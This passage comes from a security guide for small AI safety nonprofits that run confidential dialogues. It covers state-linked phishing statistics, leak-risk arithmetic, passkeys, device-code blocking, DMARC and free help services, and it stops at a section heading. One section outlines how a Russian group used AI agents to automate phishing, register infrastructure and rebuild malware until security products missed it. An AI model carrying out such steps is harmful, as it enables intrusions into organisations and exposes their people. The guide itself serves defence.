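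Richards also recounts that Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of protests against the project were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. His accusation did not answer the protesters' complaint that officials had approved the project without properly consulting the public.

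A campaign can agree with Beijing without being covert. To show that a government is steering it, an accuser needs evidence of hidden payments, instructions or false identities. Prosecutors offered such evidence against Sue Mi Terry, the former CIA analyst, but agreed to suspend the case before trial.

There appears to be no public case of a state covertly steering an AI safety nonprofit, but such an operation could take years to surface. Terry's alleged work for South Korea went on for a decade before prosecutors charged her. Many AI safety nonprofits are only a few years old, so an operation that began when governments first took an interest in them might not have come to light yet.

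## How likely a small AI safety group is to be targeted, and what it could lose

There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that a state will try to break into a particular small nonprofit in a given year. The closest figures are in Microsoft's yearly Digital Defense Reports, which sort the state-linked attacks the company detects by type of target. Think tanks and NGOs are regularly among the targets, but a group of twelve people cannot work out its own risk from these figures.

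### What the attack figures count

Think tanks and NGOs were the targets of 31% of the state-linked attacks on organisations that Microsoft detected in the year to June 2021, according to its *Russian cyberattacks pose greater risk to governments and other insights* (2021). Only governments had a larger share, at 48%. These figures exclude attacks on individual consumers. With those included, the share for think tanks and NGOs was about a quarter.

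For the year to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) put think tanks and NGOs' share of targets at 7%, behind IT companies (26%), research and academia (14%) and government (12%). They made up 13% of Russian groups' targets, 9% of Chinese groups', 8% of North Korean groups' and 3% of Iranian groups'. The online summary of the next year's report (Microsoft, 2026) has no breakdown by sector.

The drop from 31% to 7% does not mean that think tanks became safer. Their share would fall if attacks on IT companies doubled and attacks on think tanks stayed the same. One active group can also change the figures substantially. AP reports that Russia accounted for 58% of the state-sponsored hacking Microsoft detected in the 2021 period, and that Russian hackers mostly targeted government agencies and think tanks. That period included the USAID phishing emails, which all came from one Russian group.

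The share also doesn't show how many organisations were not attacked. Microsoft's 2025 report counts 623 state-linked events in the United States, more than in any other country. If think tanks and NGOs had their usual 7% of these, that would be about 44 events. Estimating the odds for one group would require knowing how many American think tanks and NGOs use Microsoft's services, and how many of the 44 events hit the same few organisations. A large institute that works on Russia might well account for several. The category is very broad, covering both an aid charity in Ukraine and an AI research group in California.

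The 2025 figures come from the warnings that Microsoft sends to customers whose accounts a state-linked group has attacked. Microsoft sent more than 20,500 of these warnings in the three years to 2021. A customer can receive one even if the attack failed, as most did, so the number of warnings overstates the number of break-ins. In the 2021 period, according to AP, Russian state hackers succeeded in 32% of the attempts that Microsoft detected and Chinese state hackers in 44%.

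Other gaps in the data lead to undercounting. Microsoft can count only the attacks it notices on its own customers, so a nonprofit that uses Google for email and Signal for messages will hardly appear in its figures. The most successful intrusions are also the hardest to count, because the victim doesn't know about them. In Belgrade, the intruders had been inside the think tank's systems for about a year before its partners received suspicious messages. Nobody knows how far the failed attempts in the data offset the missing successful ones.

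In Microsoft's 2025 report, more than half of the attacks with a known motive were for money, and only 4% were purely for espionage. The true share of espionage is probably higher, because spies try to stay hidden while extortionists have to make demands. Even so, a small group is probably more likely to be attacked by a criminal than by an intelligence service. A criminal who steals a list of dialogue participants may sell or publish it without caring what it is.

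### Reasons for concern

At least one state-linked group, TA419, has targeted AI policy experts by email. A small nonprofit that writes about export controls or AI regulation works on the same questions as those experts. Other states may be interested for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's 2025 report describes any organisation connected with East Asian policy, including NGOs and universities, as a priority target for North Korean hackers. A group that organises a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists could easily fall into that category.

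Attackers can also use small organisations to reach larger ones. Microsoft noticed a modest increase in Russian attacks on smaller businesses in countries that support Ukraine, and suggested that the attackers may see them as "pivot points" that take fewer resources to attack. A group that organises meetings is well suited to this, because it may have the private email addresses of thirty people from a dozen institutions in one spreadsheet and a good reason to email them all on the same day.

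AI has also lowered the cost of adding another target. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which studied how the Russian group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used its Claude models. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006. The group had set up AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to do much of the work of a campaign:

1. The group used AI to search public sources and build lists of people to phish.
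2. Automated workflows chose and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them.
3. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If so, they changed and rebuilt it until nothing detected it, and then prepared it for use.
4. After a break-in, the group used AI to register its own devices on the victim's system and to extract and sort the stolen data, which came to hundreds of gigabytes.

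People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Otherwise they stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

When one victim reports a malicious program, security companies update their products to recognise it, which protects every other customer. Small organisations get this protection with almost no effort, but it won't last long if agents can rebuild the program within hours. Some of the group's malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates. But the group mainly got in through device code phishing, which needs no malware, so an organisation that keeps everything in online accounts is at greater risk from a persuasive message than from rebuilt malware.

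Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, including think tanks. That figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so it is not a count of victims. The group took email from at least eight organisations. Anthropic describes three of these, none of which is a think tank: a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.

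Two other findings suggest that the cost will keep falling. In a summary of its latest Digital Defense Report for security managers, Microsoft (2026) says that freely downloadable models are only about seven months behind the leading closed ones at running attacks. Hackers can run downloadable models on their own computers, so companies such as Anthropic can't cut them off by banning their accounts. The summary also describes a test in which two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders, but that doesn't make the test less realistic for a nonprofit of ten people, as it would for a bank.

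### Reasons for restraint

The known cases in AI policy are few and small. TA419's campaign reached fewer than ten people. If about 1,000 people in the United States work on AI policy (an illustrative figure), less than 1% of them received one of the emails. Other groups may have approached more people without anyone noticing, but the public evidence does not suggest that most of the field is under attack.

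The recipients also seem to have been well established. Greig reports that they worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. Reuters could identify only one of them, Alex Engler, the former White House official. Someone choosing targets from public material will find people like Engler long before a junior researcher at a two-year-old nonprofit. But Proofpoint is more likely to see attacks on organisations that can afford its products, which weakens this argument.

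GTG-20006 used automation in its attacks but was still selective about its targets. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and it was particularly interested in military drones. It spent several days reverse-engineering the software of one drone's vision system. Even when an attack takes little effort, hackers need a reason to want the result, and an AI safety group with no connection to the war would probably have been of little use to GTG-20006.

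Even when automated emails cost nothing, each extra one gives another person the chance to report it, so an intelligence service that cares about secrecy has a reason to keep its list of targets short. This may be why UNK_SmudgedSerpent began to approach people one at a time after writing to a large group at one think tank. Microsoft's 2026 summary describes the number of AI-run attacks as still low, and people still direct most of the complex ones.

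Much of what an AI safety group knows is on its website. Its purpose is to persuade people, so it publishes its reports, its recommendations and often the names of those who agree with them. The IDAIS scientists, for example, sign their statements publicly. An intelligence service that broke into such a group might find mainly drafts of documents the group would soon publish.

How likely a group is to be targeted depends on what it does. A group that publishes nearly everything and rarely meets officials has more reason to worry about criminals than about spies. A group that runs private talks between Chinese and Western experts, or tells officials in confidence what it thinks about export controls, holds what TA419 seems to have been looking for. It should probably expect at least one serious attempt within a few years. Being small offers little protection, because an attacker who wants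 the notes of a meeting has to target whoever keeps them.

### One draft in 42 mailboxes

The chance that someone attacks a group is different from the chance that a particular document leaks. A document is only as safe as the least secure account that contains it, and people tend to underestimate how much the number of accounts affects the risk of a leak.

A draft shared by email can be more likely than not to be exposed, even when each recipient's account is very likely to be safe. Suppose a group has 12 staff and invites 30 participants to a dialogue, and all 42 people have the draft statement in their email. If each account has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 42 stay safe is 0.98^42, or about 43%. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one is therefore about 57%.

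| People who hold the draft | Yearly chance for each account | Chance of a break-in to at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2% | 57% |
| 42 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 8 | 2% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 4% |

The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones for people in this field, so the comparison between rows is more informative than any single number. Cutting the number of holders from 42 to eight lowers the risk slightly more than making every account four times as safe. An organiser can decide how many people receive a draft but has little control over how well thirty participants protect their private email.

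These figures cover a year, but a draft may be secret for only a few weeks. The assumptions behind the 57% give about 7% for one month. The real risk would be higher, because an intruder who got in earlier may still be reading the mailbox when the draft arrives. Notes kept for years are at much greater risk. If the same 42 people kept the papers of a dialogue for seven years, the chance of at least one break-in would be over 99% at the higher rate and about 77% at the lower one.

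Accounts are not really independent. In the most extreme case, all 42 depend on one supplier, and an attacker gets into either all of them or none. The chance of losing the draft then falls from 57% to 2%, but in that 2% of cases the attacker has 42 complete mailboxes, including everything the participants wrote to other people. The average number of accounts lost per year is the same in both cases, slightly less than one. Correlation therefore helps protect a secret that every account contains, since losing one copy is as bad as losing them all, but it is bad for material that differs between accounts, which can all be lost at once. If only the 12 staff accounts are compromised together and the 30 participants' accounts remain independent, the chance of losing the draft is about 47%.

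A breach at one supplier can expose many of its customers. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft sign-in tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

An intruder can also use one mailbox to phish the others. This doesn't change the 57%, because the first break-in already exposes the draft, but it exposes more people's correspondence.

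Being singled out is another source of correlation. Suppose a state takes an interest in the group in one year out of ten, and each account's risk is 11% in that year and 1% in the other nine. The average is still 2%, but the chance of losing the draft would be about 34% in an ordinary year and over 99% in the year when the state takes an interest. A group that has had several quiet years therefore cannot conclude that its precautions would be good enough if a state took an interest in it.

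The calculation leaves out several ways of losing a document. A participant may pass it on. Someone may paste the draft into an AI chatbot to translate or shorten it, which creates another copy. Microsoft's 2026 summary reports that malicious browser extensions for AI assistants were installed nearly 900,000 times and copied people's chat histories. On the other hand, some intruders, particularly criminals looking for invoices, would never open the draft. Microsoft found that attackers had collected data in 80% of the break-ins it was called in to investigate in the year to June 2025, so a group that discovers an intruder should generally assume that its files have been copied.

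### Which losses are worst

One stolen mailbox can cause different kinds of harm. The table ranks four of them, most serious first, by how badly they hurt someone and whether anyone can repair the damage.

| Loss | Who suffers most | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A participant is in danger at home | The participant and their family | Often not |
| The organiser has broken a promise of confidentiality | Participants, and later dialogues | Slowly, and perhaps never with some people |
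| The other side learns a negotiating position | The government or delegation that held it | Partly, by changing the position |
| Someone reads a draft early | The organiser and the signatories | Mostly, once the statement is public |

Danger to a participant comes first because the harm can be permanent and falls on someone who had no say in how the organiser stored the notes. The organiser can do very little once that person is back in a country where the police want to question them. The danger is that the notes record a remark the participant would never have made in front of an official. Attendance alone is unlikely to cause trouble, since the participant's government will often know about the trip. Stolen personal details add to the harm because a participant can't change their date of birth or their parents' address as they could a password. There is no public case of this happening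 after an AI safety dialogue, but the harm is serious enough to deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

A breach of confidentiality can do lasting damage even if nobody gets into trouble. Some participants will stop coming. Others will keep coming but say only what they would be happy to see in a newspaper, which is harder for the organiser to notice and leaves little reason to hold the meeting. The damage can also spread to other organisers, because few people in China and the West can take part in such talks and many of them know each other.

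The third loss could reasonably rank higher, because a government that learns how far the other side will go may get a better deal on a matter that affects millions of people. For example, if American experts had privately discussed the smallest incident they would agree to report under the proposed US-China alert system, Chinese officials who read the notes would know what to ask for. The ranking assumes that the experts have no authority to negotiate, as is normal in unofficial talks, so their notes contain only an informed guess about their government's position. That assumption is weaker if serving officials attend.

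Participants also want some of this information to reach the other government. For example, American participants probably want Chinese officials to know that they sincerely fear an AI accident, so stolen notes that reveal this do little harm. The harm comes from notes that reveal what the participants had chosen to hold back.

Early access to a draft does the least damage, mainly because it soon stops mattering. The London IDAIS participants finished their statement in three days, so an outsider had very little time to act on an early version. But people often keep old drafts after publication, with the comments and deletions still in them. These can reveal who objected to which sentence, which the final statement doesn't show, so a leak of old drafts ranks higher in the table.

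The most harmful losses are probably the least common. Outsiders may often see a dialogue's draft early, since any participant can show it to a colleague. Far fewer leaks will contain a remark that puts someone in danger. A group that plans only for the most likely loss could protect the draft but leave the notes of what participants said in a shared folder.

### What the Chatham House Rule protects

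Many organisers of private talks rely on the Chatham House Rule for confidentiality. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, devised the rule in 1927 and last reworded it in 2002. Participants may freely use what they learn, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

The rule works fairly well against the most ordinary risk, that a participant will quote someone by name in an article or conversation. It also lets participants share ideas from the meeting, which a promise of complete secrecy would prevent.

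The rule therefore keeps only names and affiliations secret, not the discussion itself. In a small meeting, speakers may still be easy to identify. If only one of the thirty participants works on the military use of AI, anyone with the participant list can guess who made a detailed remark about it. The rule also forbids hints that could identify a speaker, but people often give them without meaning to.

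The rule also doesn't bind anyone who was not at the meeting, such as a hacker or an official who receives the hacker's files. It has no legal force of its own, so a court or parliamentary committee that is entitled to demand the organiser's notes can usually still do so. If a participant breaks the rule, the organiser can normally do little more than stop inviting that person.

Participants may also have duties that prevent them from honestly promising to tell their own government nothing about a meeting. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese scientist may have no lawful way to refuse when an officer asks who said what. American participants who hold security clearances have to report some of their foreign contacts.

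The rule also does not cover the records an organiser keeps. It restricts only what people reveal, so a note-taker can put initials beside each remark without breaking it. An organiser can promise to ask everyone not to attribute remarks, but it cannot guarantee that no outsider will ever learn who made them.

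## Protecting accounts and devices on a small budget

An organiser can make the accounts that hold a meeting's notes much harder to enter, mostly with settings that a careful person can change without any training in security. For a group of about ten people, a sensible order by benefit for effort is:

1. Use passkeys or security keys on all work accounts, and turn off weaker second factors.
2. Block device codes and unapproved applications in the organisation's Microsoft or Google settings.
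3. Protect staff's personal accounts in a similar way.
4. Check regularly which devices, applications and sessions have access to each account.
5. Keep laptops and phones updated.
6. Set up email authentication (DMARC).

Passkeys come first because they do not work on false sign-in pages like the one the group TA419 used to phish AI policy experts in 2026. The second measure takes less time but mainly counters methods that Russian groups have used against other people.

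### How a passkey defeats a false page

A passkey is a pair of digital keys that a phone, laptop or security key creates for one website. The website stores one of them, the public key. The other is private, and the website never sees it. Signing in takes four steps:

1. The website sends the browser a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the website's address, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
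3. The device uses the private key to sign a message that contains the random number and the address of the page.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the address is its own.

A passkey can protect an expert who is fooled by TA419's fake Microsoft window. The attackers' server can get a random number from Microsoft and pass it on, just as it passes on a one-time code. But the browser looks for a passkey that matches the page's real address, not the address the attackers have drawn at the top of the window. It finds none, so the expert may believe the page completely and still have nothing to give the attackers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) points out that an app that generates codes cannot check which site its user is visiting.

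A security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or is held against a phone, and the private key never leaves it. Other passkeys are copied between a person's devices through an Apple or Google account or a password manager. This helps when someone loses a phone, but the passkey is then only as safe as the account that copies it. Both kinds are far better than login codes. A group that can afford only a few security keys should give them to the people who administer its accounts and run its meetings.

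A passkey protects an account much less if the account also accepts codes sent by text message. A fake login page can display a message that the passkey is unavailable and offer to send a code instead. The group therefore has to remove the weaker methods, but staff can then lock themselves out more easily. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Each person should have two keys and leave one at home.

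### What Google measured in 2019

The best public measurement of these defences is now old. Doerfler and colleagues, who worked at Google and New York University, studied what happened when Google asked for extra proof of identity after a suspicious sign-in. They used records of accounts that attackers had tried to enter between February and May 2018. The records covered more than 50,000 of these requests for bulk phishing and 453, on 214 accounts, for targeted attacks.

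| Extra proof | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 94% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100%, from few cases | Both of two attacks |

The researchers think prompts worked better than text messages because a prompt shows the device type and location of whoever is signing in, so the owner may notice a stranger. This advantage may have shrunk, because Roncone and Shields found that UNC6293, the group that deceived Keir Giles, mostly signed in through ordinary home internet connections, which can make the location look normal.

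Google's *New research* (2019) reports that no user who "exclusively" used security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation. This result is encouraging, but the paper describes only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys, so the way keys work is a better reason to trust them.

The percentages are also for single attempts, and a determined attacker makes several. The successful attacks in the sample involved between one and nine requests for proof. If attempts were independent, which they are not, text messages would stop three in a row only 44% of the time and prompts 73% of the time. The hackers for hire Google was investigating at the time charged about $750 for an account and sometimes kept trying for more than a month, and an intelligence service can keep trying for longer.

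There appears to be no equally detailed public study of attackers' current methods, but there is newer evidence about which methods they choose. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features*, writes that the three suspected Russian groups in Google's August report relied more on real account features than on fake sign-in pages. This would make sense if better sign-in protection had made fake pages less useful, although the use of real features may also have spread because it is cheap.

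### Requests that a passkey does not stop

A passkey proves that the right person is on the right website. It doesn't stop device code or OAuth phishing, because the victim signs in on the genuine page and approves the attackers' device or application. An email passkey isn't used when someone links an attacker's computer to their WhatsApp or Signal account, so it can't prevent that either.

The best defence against these requests is to make them impossible to approve. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can block all sign-ins by device code, which Microsoft advises customers to do wherever they can. The administrator should first check the sign-in records for legitimate uses, such as a screen in a meeting room, but a group of ten probably has none. The administrator can also stop staff from connecting new applications without approval, and Google's business accounts have a similar setting.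 Someone then has to review staff requests for new applications, such as a scheduling tool, perhaps once a month.

These rules do not prevent an attack through an application the organisation has already approved, and they apply only to accounts the organisation runs.

Google's Advanced Protection Program gives some of the same protection to individual Google accounts. It is free, requires a passkey or security key, and restricts which outside applications can read mail and files. Roncone and Shields note that an enrolled account cannot create app passwords. If Giles had enrolled his Google accounts, he could not have followed the fake State Department instructions, even if he had believed them. However, some older mail programs stop working, and recovering a lost account can take several days.

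### Which defence works against which attack

The table shows how well six defences work against the attacks described in earlier sections. "Stops" assumes the defence is set up properly and there is no weaker way in. "Limits" means the defence makes the attack harder, or the damage smaller or shorter. The source in each row supports the entry named beside it, and the other entries are judgements based on how each attack works.

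| Attack | Passkeys | Advanced Protection (Google accounts only) | Blocking device codes and unapproved apps | Managed and updated devices | Apple's Lockdown Mode | Regular review of sessions and devices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary-in-the-middle page | Stops | Stops | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Doerfler and colleagues, on keys |
| Device code | Nothing | Nothing | Stops | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Microsoft, on blocking codes |
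| App password | Nothing | Stops | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Roncone and Shields, on Advanced Protection |
| OAuth consent | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Lagonsin, on real sign-in features |
| Linked messaging device | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Paganini, on review |
| Malware | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | CISA, on Lockdown Mode |
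| Supplier breach | Nothing | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Cyber Safety Review Board, on forged tokens |

No single measure in the table stops every attack, but those in the first three columns together stop three of the attacks on a Google account. The regular review helps a little against every attack, though it stops none of them, and it is the only measure here that helps with linked messaging devices.

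For the review, each person checks the security page of each account for unfamiliar devices, sign-in methods, connected applications, app passwords and rules that forward or delete mail. They then check the linked devices in WhatsApp and Signal. It helps to count the devices as well as read their names, because the attackers who imitated the Belgrade conference gave their device the same name as one the victim already owned.

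How often a group should check its accounts for intruders depends on how long it is willing to leave one undisturbed. If someone breaks in on a random day and the next check finds them, they will have had access for about six weeks on average with checks every three months, or about two weeks with monthly checks. A convener could check every three months and again just before it circulates a draft.

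Updates protect against malware by closing flaws that attackers already know how to use. But they do not stop people from running a harmful program themselves, which was the aim of the false repair pages shown to guests on hotel Wi-Fi. Someone in the group should turn on automatic updates and disk encryption on every laptop, remove programs that nobody uses, and give staff everyday accounts that cannot install software for the whole computer.

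According to the table, managing a laptop does not help against false pages or device codes. A stronger version is to have the mail service refuse any computer that the organisation has not enrolled. An attacker's server would not be enrolled, so a stolen password and code would not work there. This takes more work to set up and maintain, and it annoys staff who read mail on their own phones. It is worth considering once the simpler measures are in place.

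Lockdown Mode is a setting on iPhones, iPads and Macs that turns off features spyware has exploited, such as most types of message attachment and some web technologies. CISA's *Cybersecurity Resources for High-Risk Communities*, a list of free and low-cost help, recommends it to people who expect to be targeted with the most serious kinds of commercial spyware. None of the documented attacks on AI policy experts used such spyware, so most staff can do without Lockdown Mode. Someone who travels to meet participants at serious risk from their own government has more reason to use it, even though some websites will load badly.

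### Personal accounts

Employers cannot monitor personal accounts, so their security staff tend to miss the first message, as Paganini notes. They usually learn of the break-in only when the attackers use the account to phish its owner's contacts, and by then the evidence of how the attackers got in is old.

The simplest response is to keep the organisation's business out of personal accounts, but colleagues and participants will sometimes write to those accounts anyway. The organisation can buy security keys that staff may also use at home, and set aside half an hour for everyone to enrol their own Gmail account in Advanced Protection. Staff should change the settings themselves, because an employer that asks to inspect private mailboxes will probably be refused, and would take on responsibility for anything it found there.

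Participants' accounts are a larger problem than staff accounts. In the earlier example of a draft in 42 mailboxes, the yearly chance of at least one break-in was 57%. If the organiser cut the risk for each of its 12 staff from 2% to 0.5% and did nothing for the 30 participants, the chance would fall only to about 49%. Even if staff accounts were completely secure, it would still be 45%. The rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that an organiser with money left over should offer security keys to participants before it buys anything more elaborate for the office. At $30 each, two keys for each of the 30 participants would cost about $1,800. Some participants will decline, and a few may wonder why a foreign organisation is giving them a device to plug into their laptop, so it may be better to reimburse them for keys they buy themselves.

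### What DMARC can and cannot do

DMARC helps prevent attackers from sending mail that appears to come from an organisation's exact domain. It builds on two older checks. The receiving server looks for the sending server on a list that the domain's owner has published, and it verifies a digital signature on the message. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain shown in the "From" line. The owner also publishes an instruction to deliver messages that fail both, treat them as spam, or reject them.

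A DMARC policy of "none" doesn't block forged mail, but it is useful for a few weeks because other mail providers send the domain's owner reports of who is using the domain. A nonprofit often finds that its newsletter service, donation page and event registration tool all send mail in its name. It has to authorise each of them before it tells servers to reject mail that fails the check, or they will reject its own invitations.

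A DMARC policy of rejection would have blocked the emails that Kimsuky, the North Korean group, forged from the domains of think tanks with weak settings. It would not have stopped most of the other publicly recorded impersonations. Whoever wrote as "Suzzane" Maloney used Gmail, so the message would pass Gmail's own checks. TA419 owned the lookalike domain heritiage.org and could publish a valid DMARC policy for it. Mail from a stolen account also passes DMARC checks.

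It makes more sense to buy two or three of the most obvious lookalike domains and act quickly against any others that appear than to buy them all. A ten-letter name has up to 545 variants that differ by one missing, added or changed letter or by two neighbouring letters in the wrong order. At $12 each, registering them all would cost about $6,500 a year for a single ending such as .org, and attackers could still add a hyphen or a word. According to Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline Services*, its free helpline can help an organisation report and disable a false domain.

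DMARC is still worth a few hours, mainly because it protects the people who receive mail from the group. It comes last because it doesn't keep anyone out of the group's own accounts.

### Money and hours for ten people

The planning estimates below assume two basic security keys per person at $30 each, and $6 per person a month for a discounted Microsoft plan that includes the rule against device codes. Prices and nonprofit discounts change often, and a group that uses Google may not need to pay for a plan.

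| Measure | Money in the first year | Staff time in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and security keys | $600 | 10 hours |
| Blocking device codes and unapproved apps | Up to $720 | 3 hours |
| Advanced Protection for personal accounts | None | 5 hours |
| Review every three months | None | 10 hours |
| Setting up and updating laptops | None | 10 hours |
| DMARC | None | 4 hours |
| Applying for free help | None | 3 hours |
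| Total | Up to $1,320 | 45 hours |

The total is a little over one working week for one person, although more than half of that is time staff spend on their own accounts and laptops. Later years would take less time and money, since the group keeps its keys and only has to set up new staff.

The main risk is that nobody is responsible for protecting accounts and devices. The group should put one person in charge and make sure a second knows how to do the work. Otherwise, if the only administrator is ill, travelling or deceived, nobody else can manage the accounts and devices. Both people should use a separate administrator account for changing settings and an ordinary account for reading mail, so that an attacker who gets into the mailbox cannot also switch off the protections.

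A group that runs its own mail server has more to do. In the FBI's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign* (July 2026), the agencies that warned about Zimbra advised its users to put a separate sign-in service with passkeys in front of mail systems that don't support them, record network traffic and watch for unusual transfers. Few groups of ten people could do this, which is another reason to use a large provider.

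### Free help that still operates

Several companies and charities offer help to organisations like these. Most of it was still available in the second half of 2026, but some of the people who used to provide it have lost their jobs.

Microsoft's AccountGuard is the easiest service to join. According to Microsoft's *What is AccountGuard?*, it is free for eligible Microsoft 365 customers, including think tanks and nonprofits, and Microsoft processes most applications within three working days. It warns the organisation when Microsoft confirms that a known state-linked group has threatened or broken into an account. It is one of the few services that help protect personal email, since staff can also register their own Outlook and Hotmail accounts, though not Gmail. Members can buy security keys at a discount. The service is available in 40 places, including Britain, the United States, India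 and South Korea, but not Japan or Singapore. Microsoft warns that it does not make anyone "hack-proof". Its alerts help only if somebody reads them and knows what to do next.

Project Galileo, run by the internet company Cloudflare, mainly protects websites. Woolbright, Funk and Bennett report in *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo* that the project covers more than 3,400 sites in 120 countries, including those of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One of 59 partner organisations reviews each application. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare blocked 38.5 billion attacks on civil society groups* (2026) reports that 81.7% of the malicious traffic consisted of floods meant to knock a site offline. Protection against such floods does little for a meeting organiser whose secrets are in its email.

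Cloudflare's email filter is more relevant. Nearly 10% of the emails the company processed for civil society groups contained possible phishing material. Nonprofits can get the filter free through Protect.ngo, formerly the CyberPeace Institute, which helps set it up. The filter would probably miss a polite first message with no link, and using it means one more company handles the organisation's incoming mail. A group that already has a good filter from Google or Microsoft may reasonably decide against it.

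Access Now's helpline is the most useful contact in an emergency. *Digital Security Helpline* describes it as a free, 24-hour service that accepts researchers as well as activists and journalists. The helpline replies within two hours, but it vets new clients before helping them. A referral from an organisation that Access Now already trusts speeds up the vetting.

The helpline is also under strain. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, told Kriesel in an interview for the news site Newsjunkie that his team has 25 people for the whole world and has frozen hiring. At least six other help desks disappeared after cuts in US funding, and some of them passed their cases on to Access Now. Preventive work can take six or seven months because the team studies each organisation's risks before giving advice, so a convener that wants this help before a meeting may need to ask more than half a year ahead.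 As a free general precaution, Al-Maskati recommends restarting a phone at least twice a day, because some government spyware stays only in temporary memory and has to infect the phone again after a restart.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has lost much of its capacity. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump took office, and that the agency plans to hire 300. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, writes that the agency has reduced its help even to operators of critical infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reports that it will spend a year reviewing its services. An AI policy nonprofit is not critical infrastructure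 and should not count on personal assistance from CISA.

CISA's written guidance, including its advice on passkeys, is still useful whatever the agency's staffing. Its list of resources includes Yubico's Secure it Forward programme, which gives free security keys to people at high risk, and NGO-ISAC, through which American nonprofits share warnings about attacks. Woolbright and colleagues put NGO-ISAC's network at more than 1,000 organisations. Alex Engler checked a suspicious approach with others in the field, and membership gives a small group a more organised way to do the same.

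Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write CISA's *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources*, a guide for organisations with little money, including think tanks. The guide recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, according to SoS-VO's *CISA, DHS, FBI and International Partners Publish Guide for Protecting High-Risk Communities*. The centre was still publishing advice that nonprofits can use in July 2026, when it signed the warning about Zimbra. A British group should use the centre for guidance and warnings, and go to Access Now for one-to-one help with a problem.

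### What is out of reach

Having someone watch the organisation's systems around the clock would take more than four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours, and holidays and illness would add to that. Four people is nearly half of a ten-person group. Some commercial services share analysts among many customers and charge much less. A group that holds especially sensitive material could ask a funder to pay for one, but the service would not cover participants' private mailboxes.

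A small group is also unlikely to detect an intruder who uses an unreported flaw, and it cannot easily hire security specialists to help. Al-Maskati says that nonprofits cannot match the salaries of security companies, and that some training courses cost $10,000 per person.

A professional investigation after a break-in may also be too expensive, as it was for most of the Serbian groups that received warnings in 2025. The cheapest preparation is to turn on logging in the email service and write the helpline's address on paper, because an intruder in the mailbox could read a response plan that exists only in email.

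## Protecting participants, drafts and meetings

An organiser can secure every staff account and still have a meeting's papers stolen, because a participant's mailbox, a hotel or a supplier may be easier to break into. The harm depends on what the organiser collected, who received each draft and how long everyone kept the notes.

Suppose a nonprofit with 12 staff is planning a private three-day dialogue on how countries should report AI incidents. It is inviting 30 people from China, the United States and Europe to a hotel in a third country. The director leads the dialogue and chooses the participants, a coordinator handles travel and files, and a note-taker sits in the room.

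The closest published practice comes from peace mediators, who have to protect people on several sides of a conflict. *Peacemaking and new technologies* (Jenny, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews from late 2017 to describe what mediators do and worry about, but it does not measure whether any of these practices prevent leaks. Nobody appears to have measured this for any kind of dialogue, so most advice on the subject rests on judgement.

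The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the private diplomacy organisation that published the guide, also advises mediators to include digital safety in their staffing plans and budgets. The figures in this table are rough planning estimates.

| Stage | Task | Who does it | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Decide what to collect and who can open each file | Coordinator | None | 4 hours |
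| Before | Explain the risks to each participant | Director or deputy | None | 10 hours |
| Before | Review declarations of outside pay | A board member | None | 5 hours |
| Before | Rehearse the incident plan | All 12 staff | None | 12 hours |
| Before and during | Confirm unusual requests | Everyone | None | 3 hours |
| During | Mobile data for 30 people at $25 each | Coordinator | $750 | 2 hours |
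| During | Look after phones during sensitive sessions | A member of staff | None | 4 hours |
| During | Number, collect and shred paper drafts | Note-taker | $50 | 2 hours |
| After | Delete records and publish what can be public | Coordinator | None | 4 hours |
| Total | | | $800 | 46 hours |

### Collecting less and keeping it apart

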